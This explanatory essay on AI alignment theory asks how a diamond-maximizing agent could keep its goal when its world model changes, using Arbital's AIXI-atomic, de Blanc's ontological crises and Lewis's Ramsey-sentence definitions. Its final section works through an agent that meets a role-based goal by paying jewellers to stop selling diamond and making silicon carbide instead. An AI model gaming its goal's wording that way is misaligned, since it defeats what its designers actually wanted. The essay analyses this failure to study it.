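# Defining an agent's goal object by its causal and observational role

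## Why define a diamond by what it does instead of what it is made of

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal. To plan, it needs a world model, an internal representation of its environment that it uses to predict the results of its actions. It also needs a way to rank those results, usually a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Some goals concern only the agent's own sense data, such as the pixels from a camera. An environmental goal concerns things outside the agent, and whoever writes one has to define it in terms of what the world model contains.

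A world model's ontology is the kinds of things and properties that exist according to the model, and an agent may have to replace its ontology with a better one as it learns. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that a goal stated in the old ontology may then have no clear meaning in the new one. He imagined an agent that models the world with the classical physics of atoms and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may contain no atoms as distinct objects, it no longer has an obvious way to score a state of the room.

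One family of answers defines the wanted object by its role rather than by what it is made of. The role is the set of causes, effects and relations that single the object out. On this approach, diamond is whatever is hard, bends light in a certain way and causes certain observations. Whatever actually plays the role is called its realizer.

### The diamond maximizer

Much of the discussion concerns a thought experiment from Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started for questions of AI safety. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes the task of writing a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. Unlimited computing power removes the engineering obstacles, and choosing diamond avoids the vagueness of goals such as happiness, since chemistry seems to define it exactly. If the task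 is still hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason it is hard to give a machine a goal.

The definition counts carbon atoms covalently bound (bound by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is then

$$U=\sum_i \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the time, measured along atom $i$'s own path through spacetime, that the atom spends bound in this way. Even this much took a correction, because a reader noticed that the page had the wrong number of bonds.

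A definition by composition specifies what diamond consists of. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two ways such a definition can fail. One is an unknown substrate, where the programmers do not know what carbon ultimately is. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but they cannot rule out a deeper level, and physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century.

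Programmers may know the physics perfectly and still not know which part of an agent's learned world model represents carbon. The model is a mass of numbers, and the programmers recognize the format only of its predictions of camera pixels. They might find the part that represents carbon by showing the agent some graphite and a diamond, but they would have to search again if the agent later re-encoded its model to save computation. Yudkowsky expected this problem to come first, since an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds new physics. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proposed a utility function written as specifications that match objects in a learned model. This is a sensible way to frame the problem, but whether it works depends on what the specifications contain and whether they still match after the model changes.

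### AIXI-atomic

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Its hypotheses about the environment are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its observations and rewards. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI drops the programs that predict wrongly and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. No real machine could run it, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), but it gives theorists a precise agent to reason about.

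AIXI as it stands cannot pursue diamonds, because nobody has a general rule for finding the amount of diamond represented inside an arbitrary program. Arbital gives the extreme example that the best predictor of AIXI's webcam input might be a program that simulates an entire universe, in which a superintelligent civilization arises and works out the next bits of that input. Any figure for the amount of diamond would be somewhere in that civilization's thoughts.

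Yudkowsky therefore considered a variant, AIXI-atomic, that seems to remove the difficulty. Its programmers live around 1900 and know about atoms and chemical bonds but nothing about nuclei. They allow only hypotheses that simulate classical atoms in one fixed format, which represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function goes through a simulated universe and counts the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. The programmers know where to find carbon in every hypothesis because they dictated the format.

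Classical physics gets some everyday phenomena wrong (it implies, for example, that a hot body radiates without limit at short wavelengths), so the programmers add ad hoc rules until the simulations reproduce everything they have observed. They must also specify a rule for translating simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into the data that the agent receives. The agent then works much as AIXI does. It updates the weights of its hypotheses on the evidence, calculates how much diamond each action would produce under each one, and takes the action with the highest expected amount.

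The agent's experiments then reveal nuclei. None of its hypotheses can include a nucleus, so it has to explain the data with some arrangement of classical atoms. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. A human physicist would find this theory silly, but the agent gives it nearly all the probability because it is the shortest purely atomic theory that predicts the experiments in detail.

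The utility function now counts the 6s in that universe. A real diamond on the laboratory bench appears there as a pattern of states inside the giant computer, not as a lattice of type-6 objects, so it scores nothing. Only carbon outside the simulation scores, so the agent chooses its actions for their expected effect on diamonds out there. Yudkowsky thought it unclear what behaviour this would lead to, but turning our own planets into diamond no longer raises the score.

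A wider set of hypotheses would not help by itself. Suppose the agent can also consider universes of quarks, and suppose the utility function, which finds no 6s in them, gives them all the same value $c$. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

$$EU(a)=c\,P(\text{quark universes})+\sum_{h\ \text{atomic}}P(h)\,U(h,a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison. Even if the agent is almost certain that its world is made of quarks, its choice depends only on the unlikely worlds made of atoms. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same failure in a system that learns its goal from examples. The programmers label training outcomes by the number of four-bonded carbon atoms and hard-code a tool that finds atoms in the initial world model. When protons, neutrons and electrons replace atoms as the basic objects, the tool may find no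 carbon. Learning from labels does not protect the goal if the programmers tie the interpretation of those labels to one ontology.

An agent with common sense would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would keep making diamonds. Rebinding means reattaching a term in the utility function to the right part of a changed world model. As of about 2016, Yudkowsky knew of no candidate formula for it.

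An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page rejected this framing, arguing that the problem is an artifact of the toy example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world by hand and say what diamond is in it. The commenter argued that a system that had learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could reuse that mechanism under a new physics, or its beliefs about the referent would change along with its other beliefs. According to the commenter, Nick Bostrom had independently raised much the same objection. The objection seems right about AIXI-atomic, which fails because of a restriction that no sensible designer would impose. But it does not explain what the learning mechanism should keep fixed while the physics changes, and the object's role is one candidate.

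### What people knew before they knew about carbon

People wanted diamonds, and could tell them from other stones, long before they knew what diamonds are made of. The *Arthashastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on statecraft, lists the qualities of the best diamonds. In Wisdom Library's translation, *Kautilya Arthashastra*, they are big, heavy, regular and brilliant, withstand blows, scratch vessels and refract light. The translation at Vedapath also lists withstanding blows, scratching vessels and lustre, but has turning a spindle in place of refracting light.

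It took much longer to learn what diamond is made of. Tennant's *On the Nature of the Diamond*, read to the Royal Society in December 1796, traces the question back to Isaac Newton. Newton had noticed that diamond, like oils and amber, bends light strongly for its density, and he guessed that it would burn, which later experimenters confirmed. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier burned diamonds in closed glass vessels with a large lens and found that the air afterwards clouded lime-water, as the gas from chalk does. He concluded only that diamond and charcoal are both inflammable bodies.

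Tennant heated two and a half grains of small diamonds with nitre in a gold tube and collected "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, which took up a little more space than 10.1 ounces of water. By Lavoisier's figures, the same weight of charcoal should yield very nearly 10. Tennant concluded that diamond consists entirely of charcoal and differs from it only in its crystallized form. Wisniak (2015), in *Smithson Tennant*, credits him with the proof, but doubts lasted for years. In *Some Experiments on the Combustion of the Diamond and Other Carbonaceous Substances* (1814), Davy reported that Biot and Arago suspected some hydrogen in diamond and that he himself had suspected oxygen. He burned diamonds in oxygen and obtained only carbon dioxide, whereas charcoal also gave off moisture. He eventually leaned towards Tennant's view that crystallization makes the difference.

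For decades, chemists agreed on which stones to burn while disagreeing about what diamond contained. They identified diamond by its role and later discovered that carbon filled that role. "Pure carbon" alone would have been a poor definition, since it describes charcoal almost as well as diamond. The modern definition distinguishes the two largely by specifying the four bonds each carbon atom forms in diamond.

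Demski and Garrabrant write that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs, and that people can keep their values when the particle physics changes because they do not define them at the level of particles. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens when the high level changes. A diamond maximizer might also keep its goal through a change in physics if it had a layered world model, with a concept of diamond at one level and atoms at another. The programmers would tell it to care about the hard, sparkly material, whatever that turns out to be made of. The agent could then move from four-bonded carbon atoms to four-bonded nuclei with six protons, revising its account of what fills the role without changing the role. Yudkowsky saw a problem with this, because nobody had a formal theory of probability for layered models,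 even for agents with unlimited computing power. Philosophers do have a standard device for turning a role into a definition, the Ramsey sentence, which puts variables in place of a theory's new terms.

### Properties, structures and causes

The role of diamond can consist of physical properties, such as scratching almost everything and bending light by a certain amount. Jewellers used these properties to identify diamonds without assuming anything about atoms.

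A role can also be a place in a structure. Arbital suggests a program that searches the world model for things made of six smaller things of one sort, six of another and six of a third, each joined to four things like itself in a tetrahedral pattern. Like a definition by composition, this relies on knowing the parts, but the program identifies them by their number and arrangement. It therefore needs no label for electrons or protons and does not require them to be fundamental. The programmers can run it again whenever the representation changes.

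De Blanc's method for resolving an ontological crisis also relies on structure. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. To carry the goal over, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, $U\circ\phi$ is the new one.

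The map may not depend on what anyone calls the states. It has to respect what they do. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the tables that give the result of action $x$ in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the tables that give the observations. A good $\phi$, with a companion map $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction, should make

$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\approx T_1^x \quad\text{and}\quad A_0\phi\approx A_1$$

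Translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating back should give the result the new model predicts, and matched states should look alike to the agent. De Blanc adds up the mismatches in both directions and has a program search for the smallest total. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the extra middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would say. The example is easy because each end of the corridor has its own observation. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would be too slow for large ontologies.

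Finally, diamond can be defined as the cause of particular observations. Programmers collect pictures, label the ones that show diamonds, and define diamond as whatever caused those pictures. The world model then has to represent causes in a form the utility function can read, which an arbitrary program does not. The programmers also have to specify which cause they mean, because the stone, the light reflected from it and the geological pressure that formed it all contributed to the picture.

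### Which isotopes count

A new ontology raises cases that the old definition didn't cover. The programmers of AIXI-atomic treated all carbon atoms as alike, but nuclear physics distinguishes isotopes with different numbers of neutrons. Carbon-12 has six, carbon-13 has seven, and carbon-14 has eight. The rule about type 6 doesn't specify whether the maximizer should count carbon-13 or carbon-14 atoms. Arbital includes carbon atoms with "any number of neutrons", but only someone who already knows about neutrons can write that condition.

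Defining a diamond by its role works somewhat better, but whether a diamond made of a particular isotope counts depends on which properties the role lists. The isotopes form the same chemical bonds, so they all count by hardness and lustre. A diamond of pure carbon-14 would be about a sixth heavier than an ordinary one of the same size, so a role that included the exact density of ordinary diamond would exclude it. The *Arthashastra*, which praises heavy stones, would if anything rank it higher. Carbon-14 also decays into nitrogen, with a half-life of about 5,700 years, which matters if the agent scores how long the diamond's atoms stay in place.

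Philosophers speak of multiple realizability when different physical kinds can fill the same higher-level role. Pärnpuu's (2016) philosophy master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, treats it as harder to handle than cases where a simple bridge law connects an old term with a new one. The choice about isotopes seems arbitrary and harmless, but Arbital compares it with one that is neither. People who are used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds depend on brain regions with particular functions. They then have to decide how much a chimpanzee matters, since it has many of those regions but a smaller frontal cortex. Any rule that rebinds "person" to arrangements of brain parts will determine how much chimpanzees matter, whether or not its author thought about them.

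To ask its programmers about such cases, the agent must first identify the programmers in its world model, just as it must identify diamonds. If its designers defined programmers as things built from carbon atoms, and its world model now contains only quantum fields, the agent can no longer identify the people it was supposed to ask.

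## How a Ramsey sentence turns a role into a definition

In 1929 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, wrote a paper called "Theories" about what the unfamiliar words in a scientific theory contribute to it. A theory in his sense has axioms, which contain the new words, and a "dictionary" that connects those words with the facts to be explained. Cei and French (2006), in *Looking for structure in all the wrong places*, quote the form in which he thought it best to write one:

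$$(\exists\,\alpha,\beta,\gamma):\ \text{dictionary}\,.\,\text{axioms}$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there are", and the Greek letters are variables that replace the new words. The theorist now claims that there are things that behave in a certain way, instead of claiming that electrons behave in that way. Ramsey compared additions to a theory with the sentences of a story that opens "Once upon a time". Those sentences make sense only as part of the story, and in the same way, additions to the theory have to go inside the same "there are".

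Ramsey introduced what is now called the Ramsey sentence to find out what a theory could do without its new words. The philosopher David Lewis later used it to define those words.

### The detective's three suspects

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained the idea with a story about a country-house murder. A detective gathers the household and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields. Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 on Tuesday night. X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room and later fired three shots into the study. The names are new to the listeners, and all they know about X, Y and Z comes from the story. The detective could just as well have begun "There are three people such that", which would have turned his story into its Ramsey sentence.

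Suppose the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, because the detective described three roles and reserved a name for whoever filled each, and Plum fills the first.

### From the story to a formula

The general method comes from Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). It divides the vocabulary into the new terms $t_1,\dots,t_n$, which the theory introduces, and the old terms $o_1,\dots,o_m$, which people understood before the theory came along. Old terms need not describe observations. They can belong to mathematics, or they can be words such as "because". The whole theory becomes one long sentence, its postulate:

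$$T(t_1,\dots,t_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m)$$

Putting variables in place of the new terms gives $T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m)$, which Wright (2010), in *Truth, Ramsification, and the Pluralist's Revenge*, likens to a job description. Any list of things that fits it is a realization of the theory. The Ramsey sentence is true if there is at least one:

$$\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n\,T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m)$$

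It has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the postulate. If the theory predicts that a needle will move, so does its Ramsey sentence. But the new terms no longer occur in it, so it cannot tell anyone what they mean. Rudolf Carnap, who revived Ramsey's idea in the 1950s, gave that job to a second sentence, which now bears his name:

$$\exists x_1\dots\exists x_n\,T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m)\ \rightarrow\ T(t_1,\dots,t_n;\,o_1,\dots,o_m)$$

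The Carnap sentence is the conditional that if anything realizes the theory, the new terms name things that do. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are equivalent to the original postulate. Carnap treated the Ramsey sentence as the factual part and the Carnap sentence as a convention about meaning.

Lewis thought that the convention left too much open. It does not settle what the new terms name if nothing realizes the theory, and if several things do, it does not settle which of them the terms name. He therefore required exactly one realization. In the short form that he used in 1972, with bold letters for whole lists, the definition is

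$$\mathbf t=\iota\,\mathbf x\;T(\mathbf x;\mathbf o)$$

where $\iota$ means "the one and only". Each new term names whatever stands in its place in the one list that fits. "X" names the first member of the only trio of whom the detective's story is true. The definition of X involves the roles of Y and Z as well, but it is not circular, because it contains variables where the names used to be.

### A definition of diamond that does not mention carbon

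Someone could have written a postulate for diamond around 1800, before chemists agreed on what diamond contains. It needs two new terms, $d$ for diamond and $g$ for the gas that diamond turns into when it burns. The rest is old vocabulary:

- $K(d)$: $d$ is a kind of material.
- $S(d)$: $d$ scratches ruby.
- $L(d)$: $d$ is transparent and bends light more than window glass does.
- $B(d,g)$: $d$ burns in oxygen, and the gas $g$ is the only product.
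- $C(g)$: $g$ turns lime-water cloudy.

The postulate $T(d,g)$ is the conjunction of these five clauses, and its Ramsey sentence is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[K(x)\wedge S(x)\wedge L(x)\wedge B(x,y)\wedge C(y)]$$

In words, there are a material and a gas that behave like this. The definition of diamond is

$$d=\iota x\,\exists y\,\forall u\,\forall v\,[\,T(u,v)\leftrightarrow(u=x\wedge v=y)\,]$$

Diamond is the material that, together with some gas, makes up the only pair that fits the description.

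Now suppose chemists discover that carbon dioxide and crystalline carbon with four bonds per atom together fit the roles, and that no other pair does. It then follows from the definition that diamond is four-bonded carbon. Lewis argued that the new theory can already imply such an identification. Philosophers of science had usually treated it as a separate assumption, called a bridge law, that scientists add to simplify their total theory. One of Lewis's examples is a theory that posits hormones, substances of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. Biochemists later find a chemical formula to fit each role. To complete the identification, they also need to know that, for example, a certain gland secretes nothing else.

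If this works for an agent, it can do the rebinding by inference. The programmers write $T$ once, and the agent works out from its latest theory what satisfies it, so they do not have to write a new rule for finding diamond whenever the agent's theory of physics changes. However, the new theory must still be able to express "scratches", "burns" and the other old terms.

### The utility function and what it costs to compute

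Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the world and $a$ an action. Write $d_h$ for the material that the definition picks out if $h$ is true, and $M(x;h,a)$ for the amount of material $x$ that would then exist if the agent did $a$, measured in kilogram-years so that lasting diamonds count for more. The agent maximizes

$$EU(a)=\sum_h P(h)\,M(d_h;h,a)$$

which is the expected amount of whatever uniquely satisfies the description. The formula assumes that the agent identifies the realizer once for each hypothesis, and not afresh in every future it might bring about, which is a choice with large consequences.

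To evaluate $M(d_h;h,a)$ for a single hypothesis, the agent has to find the candidate materials and gases in its model, test pairs of them against the five clauses, confirm that exactly one pair passes, and add up the amount of that pair's material over the predicted future. Few diamonds ever burn, so for most of the tests the agent must use its model to predict the results of experiments that nobody will perform.

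Uniqueness is hard to check because it is a claim about everything in the model. If each new term has a thousand candidates, a theory with two new terms has a million possible pairs, and a theory with ten has $10^{30}$ possible lists. An agent can discard most of them early, for instance by ruling out every material that fails to scratch ruby, but it still needs a complete inventory of candidates. Lewis had a similar requirement in mind when he discussed a machine whose internal states are defined only by how they respond to inputs. An engineer can identify those states for certain only with an account of the mechanism that leaves no other states to consider.

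### When nothing fits

According to Lewis, if nothing comes near to realizing a theory, its new terms name nothing. For example, "phlogiston" was supposed to name a substance that chemists once thought burning bodies give off, but there is no such substance. Such terms still have a meaning. Similarly, "the moon of Venus" names nothing, but we know what it would name if Venus had exactly one moon.

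A program, however, has to do something when it looks for $d_h$ and finds nothing. Logicians have treated empty descriptions in several ways. Gottlob Frege and Peter Strawson held that simple statements containing them are neither true nor false, which in a program would correspond to an error message. On another treatment, due to Frege and Carnap, every empty description names some arbitrary default object. An agent built that way would try to make as much of the default object as it could. The closest match to Lewis's verdict is to give every action the same utility under the hypothesis, $U(h,a)=c$. The hypothesis then has no effect on which action the agent chooses, just as the quark universes had no effect on AIXI-atomic's choices.

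One false clause is enough to cause this, because the postulate is a conjunction. Suppose the programmers add a plausible but false sixth clause, $N(d)$, that nothing scratches diamond. Gem cutters grind diamonds with diamond powder, so no material fits all six clauses. An agent that knows about gem cutting will give almost all its probability to hypotheses on which every action is equally good, so its plans will depend on the few odd worlds in which some material fits all six.

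### When something nearly fits

The detective might also have made a small mistake. If Y went to the attic at 11:37 and not at 11:17, the story as he told it is true of no one, but nobody would conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. Lewis held that the terms should name the nearest realization, provided it is near enough and no other is equally near. He thought nearness was hard to analyze but easy to understand. He also noted that scientific theories are often nearly right but rarely exactly right.

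In 1970 he proposed to handle the problem with a slightly weaker theory, which fits exactly the things that nearly fit the original one. In 1972, when he applied his method to words for mental states, he suggested requiring only that most of the commonplaces about them hold, so that a few could be wrong. For an agent this becomes a best-fit rule. Let $c_i(x,y)$ be 1 if the pair satisfies clause $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of the clause. The agent picks the pair with the highest

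$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x,y)$$

as long as the score passes some threshold and there is no tie.

With equal weights, the rule corrects for the mistake about scratching. Diamond satisfies five of the six clauses. Carbon disulphide, a clear liquid that bends light more than window glass, comes second with four, since nothing can scratch a liquid. Zircon, a clear gemstone, satisfies three. The table pairs each material with carbon dioxide.

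| Clause | Diamond | Carbon disulphide | Zircon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a kind of material | yes | yes | yes |
| Scratches ruby | yes | no | no |
| Nothing scratches it | no | yes | no |
| Is transparent and bends light more than window glass | yes | yes | yes |
| Burns to carbon dioxide and nothing else | yes | no | no |
| Carbon dioxide clouds lime-water | yes | yes | yes |
| **Score with equal weights** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
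| **Score if "nothing scratches it" counts double** | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Score if it counts triple** | 5 | 6 | 3 |

If the programmers think of hardness as the essence of diamond and give the faulty clause about scratching double weight, diamond and carbon disulphide tie, and "diamond" names nothing under Lewis's rule. If they give it triple weight, the agent makes carbon disulphide. A person would not make this mistake, because they know the clause is there to express hardness, but the score doesn't include that information.

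Lewis considered two views of which version of a theory defines its terms once the theory has been revised. If the currently accepted version does, the meanings of the terms shift with every revision, usually without anyone noticing, and many shifts too small to count as changes can add up to a large one. If the original version does, the terms keep their meanings, but the definitions must allow for near-realizations, since people who have corrected a theory believe that nothing fits the original exactly. A historian of physics might then know more about the meaning of "electron" than a working physicist does. Lewis thought either view was defensible despite its drawbacks and did not choose between them.

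The second answer looks much safer for a diamond maximizer, because under the first the agent's own research would rewrite its goal. The second keeps the programmers' text in force, and everything then depends on the best-fit rule.

### When several things fit

Suppose the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, White and Scarlet. Lewis was inclined to call the story false and to deny that "X" names anyone, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. In his 1970 paper, he objected that Carnap's sentence would let the terms name an arbitrary choice among the realizations, which he thought conceded too much to people who regard theories as mere calculating devices. He saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope for exactly one realization. A second one could be possible, as long as there isn't one in fact.

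The strict rule is harsh for an agent. Lonsdaleite is a rare form of carbon that occurs in some meteorites. Like diamond, it has four bonds per atom, but its layers stack differently, and a large pure crystal would probably pass all five of the original tests. Under the rule, an agent that had been making diamonds would lose all interest in both materials when it discovered lonsdaleite. Blue diamonds and Indian diamonds also pass the tests, so they count as rivals unless "kind of material" excludes them. Whether diamond made of carbon-13 is a separate candidate also depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

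Adding clauses to a theory can rule out rival candidates, but Lewis pointed out that a stronger theory is also more likely to have no realization. Wright adds that no settled criterion determines which principles belong in the postulate. Including too many can defeat the purpose, though users of the method tend to assume that more is better.

Lewis later dropped the strict verdict, according to Schwarz's *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, and Schwarz considers it much worse than Lewis realised. Wright agrees that having several realizations is a defect in a theory but sees no reason to call the theory false, just as nobody calls a theory false merely because it is complicated or weak.

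Cei and French describe a late paper in which Lewis argued that even a final, complete physics would have several realizations, because fundamental properties of the same category could trade places without any observable difference. They had asked how, on his earlier account, two things could differ at all if both fitted everything in a final theory. Having several realizations of this kind should not matter to a diamond maximizer, since swapping the properties would not change any prediction about which stones scratch ruby. Lonsdaleite does matter, because the agent can tell it from diamond and has to decide whether to make it.

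Carnap welcomed several realizations. He defined theoretical terms with David Hilbert's operator $\varepsilon$, which means "a thing such that", whereas $\iota$ means "the thing such that". If anything fits a description $F$, then $\varepsilon x\,F(x)$ is one of the things that fit. Two descriptions that fit exactly the same things yield the same choice, but nothing else about the choice is fixed. Carnap wanted this looseness so that physicists could later make a term more specific by adding postulates.

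Leitgeb, in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, applies the same operator to the interpretation of a whole language. Facts about the world and about how people use words leave a set of admissible interpretations, and $\varepsilon$ picks one of them. His example, from the philosopher Hartry Field, is Newton's word "mass". In relativity, relativistic mass and proper mass fit the word about equally well, but neither makes all of Newton's central claims true. On Leitgeb's account, "mass" names one of the two, and every sentence about it is either true or false, but no fact settles which quantity it names. The rival view, supervaluationism, counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every admissible interpretation, so some sentences are neither true nor false. If no interpretation is fully admissible, Leitgeb suggests using approximately admissible ones, much as Lewis used near-realizations.

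These accounts concern truth and inference, where an unspecified pick does no harm. For an agent the pick can decide everything. Suppose diamond and lonsdaleite both fit, and the agent can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Diamond (tonnes) | Lonsdaleite (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

An agent that follows $\varepsilon$ picks one material and chooses A or B, perhaps depending on which material its program lists first. An agent that prefers one plan to another only if the first is better on both interpretations cannot rank any of the three plans above another. If the programmers replace "the material that fits" with "any material that fits", the agent adds the amounts together and chooses C. This rule seems closest to what most people would want here, but it also counts everything else that passes the tests.

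Leitgeb also describes what happens to a term when one theory replaces another. If at least one interpretation is admissible under both theories, we can consistently hold that the terms still name the same things, although the facts may not require this when several candidates remain. If no interpretation is admissible under both, at least one term must have changed what it names. A maximizer could run the same check whenever it revises its model, by testing whether any of its old candidates for diamond is still a candidate.

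### The words that the definition borrows

All these verdicts assume that the old terms already have a meaning. Lewis gave them fixed, standard interpretations for unobservable things as well as observable ones. The philosopher John Winnie had proved that a scientific theory can never have a unique realization, but he allowed a word such as "bigger" to change its meaning when it applied to unobservable things. Lewis replied that "bigger" should mean the same for atoms as for apples. If even the old relations can vary freely, the Ramsey sentence conveys little more than how many things there are. Later philosophers adapted this objection from the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 argument against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world.

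Lewis could rely on his readers to know what "scratches" means, but programmers have to find scratching in an agent's world model before they can use scratching to find diamond. They might define "scratches" by its role too, as what happens when one material is pressed and dragged across another and leaves a groove, but then they have to find pressing, dragging and grooves in the model. Defining "transparent" similarly requires finding light, and "causes" can be used only if the model represents causes. Some of these definitions may also be circular. For example, Lewis thought it possible to define red as the property that tends to produce sensations of red, and sensations of red as the state that red things tend to produce. Both definitions could be correct, but nobody could learn from them what either phrase means.

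Schwarz concludes that definition by description cannot fully explain how words get their meaning, because it presupposes old terms whose meaning comes from elsewhere. Lewis thought their meaning came from use. "It's raining" means what it does because people generally try to say it only when it is raining. Schwarz doubts that a single basic vocabulary can define everything else. A reader who replied to him thought that Lewis was committed to some small basic stock, probably including words for space and time. A programmer can leave that dispute open but still has to end the definitions in terms that the program can locate without a further definition.

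Spreading the definition over many words offers some protection. Suppose the programmers have a 90 per cent chance of locating the vocabulary of each of six clauses correctly, and that the errors are independent. They have about a 53 per cent chance of getting all six right, but about an 89 per cent chance of getting at least five right, so a best-fit rule can tolerate a good deal of error. However, a new physics may well disturb several words at once. Cei and French raise a related worry about terms that apply to both observable and unobservable things. Replacing such a term with a variable loses some of the theory's factual content, while keeping the term leaves a problematic word among those everyone is supposed to understand.

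The method also needs a postulate to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* points out that such formal accounts assume someone has stated the theory as a set of axioms, which has proved difficult for many scientific theories. Five clauses about diamond are easy to write down, but they depend on the ordinary understanding of "scratches", which is much harder to put into axioms.

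Programmers could avoid the search for old terms by using only words for the agent's sense data, whose format they know. Ramsey's toy example used reports of this kind, such as seeing blue and feeling one's eyes open. Carnap also wanted his old terms to come from a language of observation. Lewis said he would not be surprised if anyone who tried this ran into trouble with multiple realizations. A description of diamond in terms of pixels alone is too loose to single it out, and the programmers have not yet found the terms in the model that would.

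## Valuing the role or valuing what fills it

A description such as "the hardest clear stone that jewellers sell" can fit different materials at different times, so an agent that values diamond under this description has to know when to apply it. On the role reading, the agent applies the description to each future it might bring about and values whatever fits there. On the realizer reading, it identifies the material that fits the description before it acts, and values that material in every future, whether or not the description still fits.

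On Lewis's account, as Schwarz explains in *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, the sense of a word defined by a role is a function from possible worlds to whatever fills the role in each of them. Let $R$ be that function. Let $h$ be a hypothesis about the world, $h_0$ the state of the world under that hypothesis just before the agent acts, and $(h,a)$ the future that follows if the agent does $a$. As before, $M(x;h,a)$ is the amount of material $x$ in that future. The two utility functions are

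$$U_{\text{role}}(h,a)=M(R(h,a);\,h,a)$$

$$U_{\text{realizer}}(h,a)=M(R(h_0);\,h,a)$$

The utility function built earlier from Lewis's definition used the realizer formula, with $d_h=R(h_0)$. In that formula, the agent's choice affects only how much of each material there is, while in the role formula it also affects which material counts.

### A cheap way to make diamonds

Jewellers sell carbon diamond, and it is the hardest clear stone they sell. Under plan A, the agent makes 100 tonnes of it. Under plan B, the agent makes 1,000 tonnes of clear silicon carbide, which is cheaper and a little softer, and pays jewellers to stop selling diamond. Silicon carbide is then the hardest clear stone they sell. Counting only what the agent makes, the plans score as follows:

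| Plan | Carbon diamond (tonnes) | Silicon carbide (tonnes) | What fills the role afterwards | Utility on the role reading | Utility on the realizer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | carbon diamond | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | silicon carbide | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that values the role prefers plan B, while an agent that values what fills the role prefers plan A. Anyone who wanted diamonds would also prefer plan A, since plan B produces none and ruins the diamond trade.

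The example works because jewellers can change what they sell. The agent could not have changed which material fits the five clauses from around 1800, because no payment will make silicon carbide burn to carbon dioxide and nothing else. If every clause depends only on what a material is like and on the laws of nature, the same material fits in every future the agent can reach, and the two readings agree. They can disagree when a clause mentions a material's price, rarity or use, its rank among its rivals, or what people observe. A definition by observational role always has clauses about what people observe.

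### When the agent is unsure what fills the role now

Suppose the agent still knows little about the jewellery trade. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that carbon diamond is the hardest clear stone on sale, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that jewellers have already replaced diamond with silicon carbide. It also considers a plan C, which makes the same 1,000 tonnes of silicon carbide as plan B but leaves the jewellers alone.

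| Plan | Expected utility on the role reading | Expected utility on the realizer reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 |
| B | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 1,000 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |
| C | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |

On the realizer reading, the agent no longer chooses plan A. It is 90 per cent sure that its goal is carbon diamond, but silicon carbide is so cheap that the 10 per cent chance that silicon carbide is the goal matters more to its choice. It would switch back to plan A if that chance fell below 1 in 11. The realizer reading therefore does not guarantee diamonds while the agent is unsure what it is supposed to make.

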